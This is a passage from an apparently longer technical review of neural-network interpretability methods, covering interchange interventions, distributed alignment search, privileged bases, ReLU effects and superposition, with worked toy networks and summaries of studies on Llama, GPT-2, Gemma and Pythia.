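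Some of these explanations differ very little. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every perfect alignment. Four of 56 formulas passed, in twelve alignments. Two of the four are

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big),$$

which use the same neurons and differ only in which values count as true and which as false. Most readers would call them one explanation. The disagreement about location is more serious, since either of two neurons in the first hidden layer passes as the carrier of "$A$ or $B$".

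The circuit-first numbers are larger partly because neurons are labeled without intervening on the network. In one circuit, the output neuron takes input from two others, $P$ and $Q$. Across the network's four possible inputs, $(P, Q)$ takes only the values (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output is 0, 1 and 0 respectively. The labels "not $P$" and "$Q$ and not $P$" both fit these outputs and differ only when $(P, Q)$ is (0, 0), which no input produces. An experimenter could produce it by setting $P$ to its value on network input (0, 1) and $Q$ to its value on network input (1, 1). The network's output would then rule out one of the labels.

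The thousands of alignments from the algorithm-first search are stronger evidence because they held up under interventions. They are also neuron-aligned, so these networks pass the neuron test, but for too many explanations. Adding noise during training did not significantly change their number. Training one network on several gates reduced it, up to about four gates, and training to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of passing formulas. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

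Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works for that purpose, but someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs more. For this second purpose, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those of the parts it leaves out.

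### The right month by ordinary addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, works out which month is six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 to February. It does the same with weekdays and hours. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle. That suggested the model would instead go six steps around the circle, which amounts to addition modulo 12.

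The best evidence comes from swaps between tasks. Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find the subspaces in the middle of the network that carry the result, then copied the contents of those subspaces from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February". On the months task, such swaps gave the predicted answer about as often as the model is right without intervention, and on all three tasks they did so at least 40% of the time.

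Swaps in the other direction are more informative. Copying the state from a question about months into an addition prompt made the model give the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting an odd error in which it says 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month. Two questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their states led to different numbers after the swap. If the model had added modulo 12, 3 and 15 would already have been indistinguishable in the copied state.

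They also found periodic patterns in the same layer, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one block. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. Individual neurons were useful units here, although the neurons for each period work as a group.

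Llama is not perfectly accurate, however. It correctly answers only 65.3% of the questions with offsets of up to 24 months, and Feucht and colleagues trained DAS on questions it gets right. For one model and one family of tasks, the study shows that correct answers can come from a procedure other than the expected one.

### Are correct answers to hard questions evidence?

One could object that this underrates behaviour. A network that is right on inputs it never saw in training hasn't merely memorized answers. If it is also right on cases chosen to make the usual shortcuts fail, it presumably uses the general method.

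The objection is correct about shortcuts that would have produced errors, and comparisons between networks give it some support. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports that models matched on how well information can be read from their activity still differed in robustness to unfamiliar inputs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. Their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but they disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions, and their internal representations still differed. Harder cases and case-by-case comparisons can reveal differences that don't show up in an average.

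Llama's answers about months are a good test of the objection. The model is always right when the answer falls in the same year, as with three months after June, but its accuracy drops to 55.0% when the count passes December. Feucht and colleagues argue that if a model moved around a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. Llama's behaviour alone is therefore a reason to doubt that it moves around a circle.

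But this reason rests entirely on Llama's mistakes. If Llama had answered the harder questions correctly too, both procedures would have predicted every answer, and the answers would have given no reason to prefer either. A correct answer supports one algorithm over another only if the other was likely to get it wrong. A perfect score therefore rules out the algorithms that would have gotten any answer wrong, but it doesn't change how plausible the remaining ones are relative to each other.

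There may be several left. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate a formula with three truth values $a$, $b$ and $c$, and it reached an accuracy of 99.7%. It could have computed either of

$$(a \land b) \lor c \qquad \text{or} \qquad (a \lor c) \land (b \lor c),$$

which agree for all eight combinations. No choice of held-out inputs can separate them, but an interchange intervention can. Take a base in which only $b$ is true and a source in which only $a$ is true. Swapping a location that carries $a \lor c$ makes the answer true, while swapping one that carries $a \land b$ leaves it false. (A location that carries just $a$ also makes it true, so one needs a further source in which only $c$ is true.)

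Li and colleagues kept only inputs that the network answered correctly and began with a deliberately crude high-level model with only the final answer as a variable. Its IIA was about 78% at one location. They then split the inputs into two groups so that swaps within each group succeeded. The expression $a \land b$ was always false in one group and always true in the other, which suggested adding it as a variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for this variable at another location. They conclude that the network computes $(a \land b) \lor c$.

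Knowing how the training task is built may also help predict the algorithm. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes small networks that can solve a task either with two neurons that compute the answer from one input direction, or with one neuron per data point. Which solution they learn depends on how well that direction separates the answers. In this example, the algorithm is obvious from the individual neurons.

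### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Researchers can ask whether two accurate networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare networks $A$ and $B$, they make variants of $A$ by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of $A$ or $B$, measuring closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variants should be closer to $A$ only about half the time. They repeat this with variants of $B$ and combine the results into a score from 0 (variants are always closer to the network they came from)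 to 1 (variants are closer to it only half the time).

They tested the score on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list first and two that detect duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it, which gave 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Grouping the networks by accuracy would have put all 600 in one class.

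In pretrained language models, the correct grouping is less certain. On a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, compared with 0.13 between the families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

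Because the comparison allows linear maps, rotating a layer doesn't make it look like a new algorithm, as it would in a comparison of individual neurons. A non-linear change in the encoding could still look like a new algorithm. Even a reliable score would only show whether two networks match, so someone would still have to explain how one of them works.

### Four readings of a failed neuron test

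Suppose that a network answers every input correctly but fails an interchange test on its neurons. The high-level model may be wrong. Or it may be right, and the experimenter tried the wrong neurons, the concept lies in a rotated subspace, or the layer encodes it non-linearly. Three further experiments on the same layer give different results under these readings:

| Reading | Test every division of the neurons | Test the best linear change of coordinates | Test a non-linear alignment map |
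|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong neurons | passes | passes | passes |
| Rotated subspace | fails | passes | passes |
| Non-linear encoding | fails | fails | passes |
| Wrong high-level model | fails | fails | should fail |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, and the experiment in that column distinguishes the two interpretations. For example, testing every division of the neurons distinguishes "wrong neurons" from "rotated subspace". That is easy with two neurons but infeasible with thousands, so in a large layer one can instead learn a rotation and examine the directions it finds. If each direction has nearly all its weight on a few neurons, and no other variable's directions use those neurons, the experimenter probably tried the wrong neurons.

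Searching for a linear change of coordinates can distinguish a rotated subspace from a non-linear encoding, as long as the search isn't limited to rotations. In the conjunction network from 2022, every rotation failed.

The hardest distinction is between a non-linear encoding and a wrong high-level model. According to the table, a wrong model "should" fail, but a sufficiently flexible map can make it pass. Sun and Toneva point out that if one allows every alignment, almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm. A pass therefore means little unless the map also works on inputs it wasn't fitted to, and rival high-level models do worse with equally flexible maps.

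A failure can be more conclusive, because no map can recover the variable from a layer if two inputs produce the same state there but differ in the variable's value. In the one-neuron network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are two such inputs. The variable could still be present in an earlier layer.

Swapping a complete activation vector also rules out the choice of axes as the cause of a failure. Li and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. The network read ten short statements about who filled which container with what, then answered a question about one of them. It was right more than 98% of the time. In their high-level model, the network finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement in the list. Among inputs that the network answered correctly, only 24% of pairs passed the swap test in both directions. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded,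 they found that the high-level model worked for questions about the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between.

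## When does a layer's architecture make single neurons special?

The rotation argument assumes that no activation function comes between a rotation and its inverse. But most hidden layers apply one to each neuron, commonly ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves all others unchanged. If ReLU ruled out rotations, a ReLU network might not be able to fail the neuron test the way the 20° network does.

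Rotating neurons' values before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change what the next layer receives. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). If one rotates (1, −1) by 45° first, the result is about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The next layer then receives −1 instead of 0 from the second neuron. The only invertible linear changes that one can make before ReLU and undo afterwards without affecting the output are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers, neither of which mixes two neurons.

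In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged if something about the architecture makes its directions special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. They write that a privileged basis may encourage features, the properties of the input that a network represents, to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

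A transformer contains some layers with a privileged basis and some without. Each MLP block multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies an activation function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The entries between the two matrices are the block's hidden neurons, and their basis is privileged. The residual stream has no privileged basis because one can rotate it freely. The remaining question is whether ReLU prevents a network from failing a causal test on its hidden neurons.

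### A ReLU that changes nothing

It doesn't, because ReLU has an effect only on negative numbers. In the 20° network, $h_2$ is never negative and $h_1$ is negative on just one input, where it is −0.34. Add 1 to $h_1$, apply ReLU to both neurons and subtract the 1 again at the output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ), \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 2.8.$$

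| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $o$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.66 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 1.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

ReLU never receives a negative number, so the outputs are the same as before, and the same two swaps fail. For example, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping $h_1$ gives $1.60 + 0.94 - 2.8 = -0.26$, the same wrong answer as before. The network has a privileged basis and answers every input correctly, yet its neuron-aligned IIA is still 93.75%. Swapping along axes turned by 20° still succeeds in all 32 cases, because the added 1 is the same in every base and source.

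The added 1 isn't necessary. Applying ReLU to the original neurons changes the −0.34 to 0 and raises the output on (0, 1) from −1.20 to −0.86, which is still "false". The outputs on the other three inputs don't change. Neither of the two failed swaps uses the value that ReLU changed, so both still fail.

Training can produce much the same kind of network. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with a ReLU hidden layer to reproduce their own inputs. When the hidden neurons had biases, constants that training can adjust, training made all the biases positive, which moved the neurons into the range where ReLU has no effect. Without biases but with enough input features, the networks made up for the missing constant by averaging over many features. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the task, since copying an input doesn't require a non-linearity. The hidden layer of a conjunction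 network doesn't require one either, because a weighted sum and a threshold at the output are enough.

### When the task needs the ReLU

A distance is different. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ equals $|a-b|$, but two ReLU neurons can compute it:

$$|a-b| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The first neuron is active when $a$ is larger and the second when $b$ is larger. Rotating their inputs before the ReLU destroys information. If $d = a-b$, the neurons receive $(d, -d)$, which a 45° rotation turns into $(\sqrt2\,d, 0)$. When $d$ is negative, the ReLU then outputs $(0, 0)$, the same as when $a$ and $b$ are equal, so no later layer can recover the distance between $a$ and $b$.

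Yamins and Nayebi (2026) generalize from such cases in *Contravariance Theory*. They compare two networks in which a linear map plus a constant converts one network's values into the other's, both just before one layer's ReLU and just before the next layer's. Every neuron in the first network that the task "uses" must then match a single neuron in the second, apart from a change of scale. The task uses a neuron if its value before the ReLU is negative for some inputs and positive for others, and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. This is because a ReLU neuron's output, plotted against its input, bends at zero. A linear map can't remove that bend, so the other network must have a neuron that bends in the same place.

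They also give a lower bound. If $m$ is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of the given architecture can solve the task, and the layer has $d$ neurons, then at least a share $m/d$ of the neurons must match. For conjunction $m$ is zero, since no neuron has to cross its zero point, and the bound guarantees nothing. Even for $|a-b|$ it is only one. As long as $a$ and $b$ differ by less than 10, a network can also compute the distance as

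$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+10) + 10,$$

where the second neuron never reaches its bend. With $a-b = -4$, for example, this gives $0 - 6 + 10 = 4$.

The theorem applies to pairs of networks that are already linearly equivalent, although Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate equivalence. It matches neurons in one network with neurons in the other, but the interchange test is still needed to determine whether a matched neuron carries a variable of some human-readable algorithm.

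### Several neurons for one concept

Suppose a network computes $|a-b| + c$, where $c$ is never negative. It has three hidden neurons, $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ and $n_3 = c$, and outputs their sum. The high-level model stores the distance $|a-b|$ in a variable $D$, then adds $c$. If the base input $(a, b, c)$ is $(5, 2, 10)$ and the source input is $(1, 5, 20)$, the distance is 3 in the base and 4 in the source. Replacing the base's $D$ with the source's should therefore give $4 + 10 = 14$.

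| Swapped neurons | State after the swap | Output | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ only | (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 14 |
| $n_2$ only | (3, 4, 10) | 17 | 14 |
| $n_1$ and $n_2$ | (0, 4, 10) | 14 | 14 |

A single neuron fails here because $a$ is larger in the base and $b$ is larger in the source. If $a$ is larger in both, swapping $n_1$ alone is enough. When $a$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, swapping either neuron alone gives the right result 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for swapping neither and 100% for swapping both.

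An experimenter who tests only one neuron at a time would reject a correct high-level model. This failure differs from the 20° network's because the experimenter can fix it without a rotation. Nothing else uses $n_1$ and $n_2$, so the experimenter can assign both to $D$ and leave $n_3$ for $c$, and the assignment is still neuron-aligned.

Training can produce such pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six hidden neurons to output the absolute values of three inputs. It ended up with two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative.

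In the shifted 20° network, larger groups don't help. Both neurons depend on both inputs, so if $V_1$ gets both neurons, no neuron is left for $V_2$. The best score is still 30 of 32. The same problem can occur in a layer of any width if two concepts depend on the same neurons.

### More features than neurons

The neurons in the 20° network are shared because Geiger and colleagues chose the weights that way. A trained network may share its neurons because it has too few of them. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. If a network assigns features to nearly perpendicular directions, each active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference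 does little harm if the features are sparse (each is absent most of the time), because then they rarely occur together.

The smallest example has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a single neuron without an activation function:

$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \hat f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h).$$

If only $f_1$ is present, $h$ is 1 and the network outputs (1, 0). If only $f_2$ is present, $h$ is −1 and the output is (0, 1). If neither is present, the output is (0, 0). So the network is right on every input as long as the two features never occur together. If they did, $h$ would be 0, as if both were absent.

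An interchange test fails here because it treats the two features as separate variables. If the base has only $f_1$ and the source has only $f_2$, swapping the value of $f_1$ should remove $f_1$ and add nothing, but swapping $h$ also brings in $f_2$. Over the nine pairs of allowed inputs, swapping $h$ gives the predicted output five times, as often as swapping nothing does. No rotation can help, because the layer has only one dimension. The sharing is more serious than in the 20° network, which had two dimensions for two variables. When there are more features than dimensions, no linear change of coordinates can give each feature its own coordinate.

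Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU at the output. When all features were always present, the networks represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions like $f_1$ and $f_2$ above. At 90%, they represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

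These networks had no activation function in the hidden layer, so their axes weren't privileged. To see what a privileged basis changes, Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, again of unequal importance. Copying can do without the ReLU, but this task can't. They then varied how often each input was non-zero:

| Share of the time each input is non-zero | Hidden neurons after training |
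|---|---|
| 100% | each dedicated to one feature |
| 30% | still each dedicated to one feature |
| 10% | a few respond slightly to other features |
| 1% | many dedicated to one feature, others highly mixed |
| 0.1% | all highly mixed |

Every row used the same architecture and the same target function. Changing only the data took the neurons from pure to thoroughly mixed, so the activation function alone doesn't determine whether concepts line up with neurons.

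The mixed networks only approximate the absolute values, so they don't solve their task perfectly. An output threshold could hide such small errors, as it hid the slight mixing in the conjunction network at 5°. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

### Rotating a trained network

If the axes of a trained network were arbitrary, one could rotate a layer and train the later layers to compensate. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the others on the same data. They then repeated the procedure for each later layer in turn.

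Retraining couldn't undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as if the layers had been frozen at random weights and never trained. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time still raised the error significantly, and more so for deeper layers. The distance example shows how this can happen. After a rotation, ReLU may delete information that the original layer kept.

But the axes that work aren't unique. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched their neurons one to one in the way that maximized their total correlation. If training always led to the same neurons in a different order, the average correlation of matched neurons would be close to 1. It was far below that and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained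 ones.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) uses a different comparison and reaches a more favorable conclusion about single neurons. Its measure also pairs neurons with similar responses, but it lets a neuron split its match among several partners, so it can compare networks of different sizes. Each neuron has a fixed amount of matching weight, which keeps a large network from looking similar to everything. Suppose networks $X$ and $Y$ have three neurons each, with nothing in common, and $Z$ has six neurons and contains both sets. If every neuron takes its best partner, $X$ and $Y$ each match $Z$ perfectly, whereas their soft-matching scores with $Z$ are both 50%.

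They then gradually rotated one network's axes from the original neurons to a random basis, recomputing the score along the way. The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. This happened for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and for those with different architectures or training data. A rotation preserves all distances between activation vectors, so the score shouldn't have changed on average if the axes were arbitrary.

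The two results are compatible. Khosla and Williams show that one network's neurons resemble another's more than random directions do, while Brown and colleagues show that the resemblance is far from complete.

Neither study shows that the activation function is the cause. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by changing the axes along which the activation function acts. He trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR images. He used tanh, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, but applied it along chosen directions that mostly didn't coincide with the neurons. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. He avoided other influences that might favor particular axes, such as the Adam optimizer, and put no activation function before the layer he examined.

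To see where the activations lay, Bird rotated a cone, his "spotlight", through the plane between two of these directions and counted the activation vectors inside it. At his usual setting, the cone extends about 26° to each side. If the vectors cluster around the axes, the count rises and falls as the cone turns. The count was low throughout before training, but afterwards it rose and fell in step with the tanh directions. In the comparison he reports for one digit network, neither the standard basis nor a random one produced such a pattern.

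This is good evidence that the activation function can draw a layer's activations towards particular axes, and that neurons are special because it normally acts along their axes. But the effect was uneven. In some planes up to about 90% of the data fell within the cone at the peaks, while in many others almost none did. The networks were also small, and a cluster of activations along an axis doesn't show that the axis represents a concept. Bird found individual axes in a CIFAR network that seemed to respond to sky and water, to vehicles, or to eyes. However, he hand-picked these examples, calls his interpretations subjective, and notes that other axes showed no such preference.

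### Axes that the architecture doesn't single out

By contrast, the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream should be no more special than random directions. Elhage and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study of outlier coordinates, using a language model with 200 million parameters. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. After a random rotation of the activations, the extremes disappeared and the values followed the bell-shaped distribution expected of arbitrary axes.

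They next trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. These models performed essentially as well as the original, even when every layer worked in a different basis. Their streams no longer had extreme coordinates, so the model evidently doesn't need them. The extreme coordinates look like a side effect of training, and Adam remains the most likely cause. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If one rotates a network's parameter space, trains the network and then undoes the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

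Extreme values don't show that a coordinate carries anything meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked instead for agreement between models. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families. For each pair of models, they matched each coordinate in one model's stream with the best-correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the models' own axes in every pair.

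Single coordinates also correlated slightly better than random directions with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the type of feature. But the best rotation de Varda and colleagues found did far better than the models' own axes on almost every comparison. The gap was smaller only for recordings of human brain activity.

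De Varda and colleagues also followed the Pythia models through training. At the start, the advantage of the models' own axes over random ones was 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, with most of the increase in the later part of training. So some alignment with coordinates develops even where no activation function acts on them. They raise the possibility that a coordinate may take on the selectivity of a few MLP neurons that write to it strongly. They also note that an earlier study of convolutional image networks found the networks' own axes much closer to the best rotation than they are in language models.

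A privileged basis therefore encourages concepts to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. A failed neuron test in a ReLU layer is a reason to check whether the neurons ever receive negative values on the test inputs. If they don't, the layer is linear on those inputs, and its ReLU gives no reason to prefer the neurons to any other axes.

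## What did a search over rotated directions find in trained networks?

Geiger and colleagues could undo the rotation in the 20° network because they had chosen the angle. In a trained network, nobody knows which rotation separates the concepts, or whether any does. They therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for such a rotation using gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks.

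### How the search works

The experimenter first fixes a trained network, a high-level model, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions each high-level variable gets in that layer. The search starts from an arbitrary orthogonal matrix $R$ and repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and on one source input for each variable to be swapped, and store the layer's activation vectors.
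2. Multiply each vector by $R$.
3. In the base's rotated vector, replace the coordinates reserved for each variable with those from its source.
4. Multiply the result by $R^{-1}$, put it back into the layer and let the network finish the base run.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model and note its output.
6. Adjust $R$ slightly, so that the network gives this output a higher probability.

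For base $b$ and sources $s_1, \dots, s_k$, steps 2 to 4 put the layer into the state

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big).$$

The projection $P_j$ keeps the coordinates that belong to variable $j$ and sets the others to zero. $P_0$ keeps everything that should stay as it was in the base. If $y^*$ is the high-level model's output after the same swap, the search minimizes the cross-entropy loss

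$$L(R) = -\sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} \log p_R\big(y^* \mid b, s_1, \dots, s_k\big),$$

where $p_R$ is the probability that the network assigns to an output when its layer is in the state $h_{\text{new}}$. Only $R$ changes. In their 2022 method, Geiger and colleagues had kept the alignment fixed and trained the network's weights to fit it. DAS keeps the weights fixed and trains the alignment.

The 20° network shows why DAS doesn't maximize interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) directly. In this network, $R$ has only one adjustable number, the angle by which it turns the layer back. IIA is 30 of 32 swaps for angles from 0° to about 13.8°, and 32 of 32 from there to about 23.5°. Within each range, a small turn doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the angle. The network's output, however, changes smoothly with the angle.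 In a swap that fails at 0°, the output rises from −0.26 at 0° to −0.06 at 10° and 0.08 at 20°.

A low loss and a high IIA don't always coincide. If we read the output as the log-odds of "true", gradient descent from 0° stops near 10°, where two swaps still fail. It stops there because turning further lowers the probability the network assigns to its answer in other swaps. Multiplying the output by ten raises these probabilities without changing any answers, and the search then stops near 16°, where all 32 swaps succeed. The true angle is 20°, so even a perfect IIA locates the direction only approximately.

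If DAS assigns several dimensions to a variable, the swap depends only on the subspace they span. Rotating the axes within that subspace changes $R$ but not the result of any swap, so the individual directions needn't mean anything.

The matrix $R$ has $n^2$ entries for a layer of $n$ neurons, or about 0.26 million for 512 neurons. Rotating all of a sentence's activation vectors in one layer of BERT together would take a matrix with 15.4 billion entries, so Geiger and colleagues search only one vector per layer. Gradient descent can't choose the layer or the number of dimensions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that users of standard DAS have to try different numbers of dimensions by hand.

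### A change of variables

An ordinary intervention overwrites a neuron with a fixed number. A distributed one does something else. If we swap $y_1$ in the 20° network, the first neuron becomes

$$h_1 = 0.94\,y_1(s) - 0.34\,y_2(b),$$

which comes partly from the source and partly from the base. The definition of constructive abstraction, which assumes ordinary interventions, therefore doesn't cover this case as it stands.

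In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues solve this by changing the variables first. In the rotated coordinates, the 20° network is

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2, \qquad o = 1.28\,y_1 + 0.60\,y_2 - 1.8.$$

The rewritten network has the same outputs as the original, but each high-level variable now has its own hidden unit. Swapping $y_1$ is an ordinary intervention on this network, so the original definition applies. The rewriting preserves all information because every state of the neurons corresponds to exactly one state of the new coordinates. Only the second step, abstraction, loses information, because it groups coordinates and treats different values as the same.

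*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes the same two steps explicit. First, an invertible alignment map turns each layer's neurons into an equal number of new coordinates. The experimenter then sorts these coordinates into non-overlapping sets, one for each high-level variable and one for the leftovers. If the map changes nothing, each high-level variable is aligned with a set of the original neurons.

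DAS can therefore use any alignment that maps variables to sets of neurons, as long as each variable gets as many dimensions as it had neurons. The best rotation can't score lower than the best choice of neurons, but gradient descent may fail to find that rotation.

### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a network trained on hierarchical equality, where the correct answer is the truth value of $(w = x) = (y = z)$. Each object is a random vector of four numbers. The network has three layers of ReLU neurons, with 16 per layer in the smaller version and 32 in the larger. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered every example correctly, including ones with vectors it had never seen.

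The main high-level model is again the one with a variable for each pair. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* illustrates a swap with the base BBCD and the source ABCC. Exactly one pair matches in each, so the answer to both is "false". If the base takes the first variable's value from the source, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer should be "true". A network that gave the base's or the source's answer would fail this test.

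They compared this model with two others. One stores only whether the first pair matches, and the other stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. Each of the three would solve the task perfectly. For each high-level model, they learned a rotation from 640,000 examples, balanced so that guessing scores about 0.5. They also matched the models to sets of neurons in two ways. A brute-force search tested groups of neighbouring neurons, and a second procedure picked the neurons closest to the learned rotation.

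| Stored variables | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Brute-force neuron search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| | Neurons closest to the rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Whether the first pair matches | DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| | Brute-force neuron search | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| | Neurons closest to the rotation | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
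| The first object | DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | Brute-force neuron search | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| | Neurons closest to the rotation | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The DAS rows are for the 16-neuron network with eight dimensions per variable, so the two pair variables together fill the layer. Fewer dimensions are nearly enough, as IIA in the first layer is 0.88 with one direction per pair and 0.97 with two. In the 32-neuron network, DAS reached an IIA of 0.99.

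The high scores for the first pair alone are consistent with the main result. If a layer carries both relations in separate subspaces, it carries the first one, so a model that includes only the first should pass too. The model that stores the first object is a real alternative. It is also a correct algorithm, but DAS scored close to chance on it in every layer, even though the same method fit another correct algorithm perfectly. This is evidence against the worry that a rotation can fit anything.

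In the later layers, the scores for the two relations fall to near chance. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and measured IIA on held-out data. Rotations gave the same decline by the third layer, but a flexible non-linear alignment map gave near-perfect scores in all three layers. The decline therefore shows only that DAS can't find a rotation that isolates the relations in the later layers, not that those layers have lost them.

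Some of the lower scores also reflect failures of the search. In the third layer, the brute-force search scored 0.57 for the first pair, while DAS scored 0.50 in both versions of the network. The best rotation can't do worse than a group of neurons of the same size, so DAS missed at least one better alignment. In the first layer, the rotation that scored 1.00 for both pairs includes an eight-dimensional subspace for the first pair, which should score about 1.00 by itself. But when DAS searched for the first pair alone, with the same number of dimensions, it reached only 0.90. If both searches used the same trained network, the second missed a solution that the first had found.

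A low DAS score can therefore mean either that no subspace of the layer carries the variable or that the search didn't find it. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a variant of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace, and searched for where two versions of a language model represent the carry in arithmetic with four-digit numbers. On held-out problems, swapping the selected subspace produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

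### A relation or two stored objects?

A subspace can pass the swap test for "the first pair matches" without encoding whether the pair matches. Suppose it stores $w$ and $x$ separately and a later layer compares them. Swapping the subspace then brings in both objects from the source, so the later layer finds a match exactly when the source pair matches. All the swaps succeed, although the network hasn't yet compared the two objects at the point of the swap.

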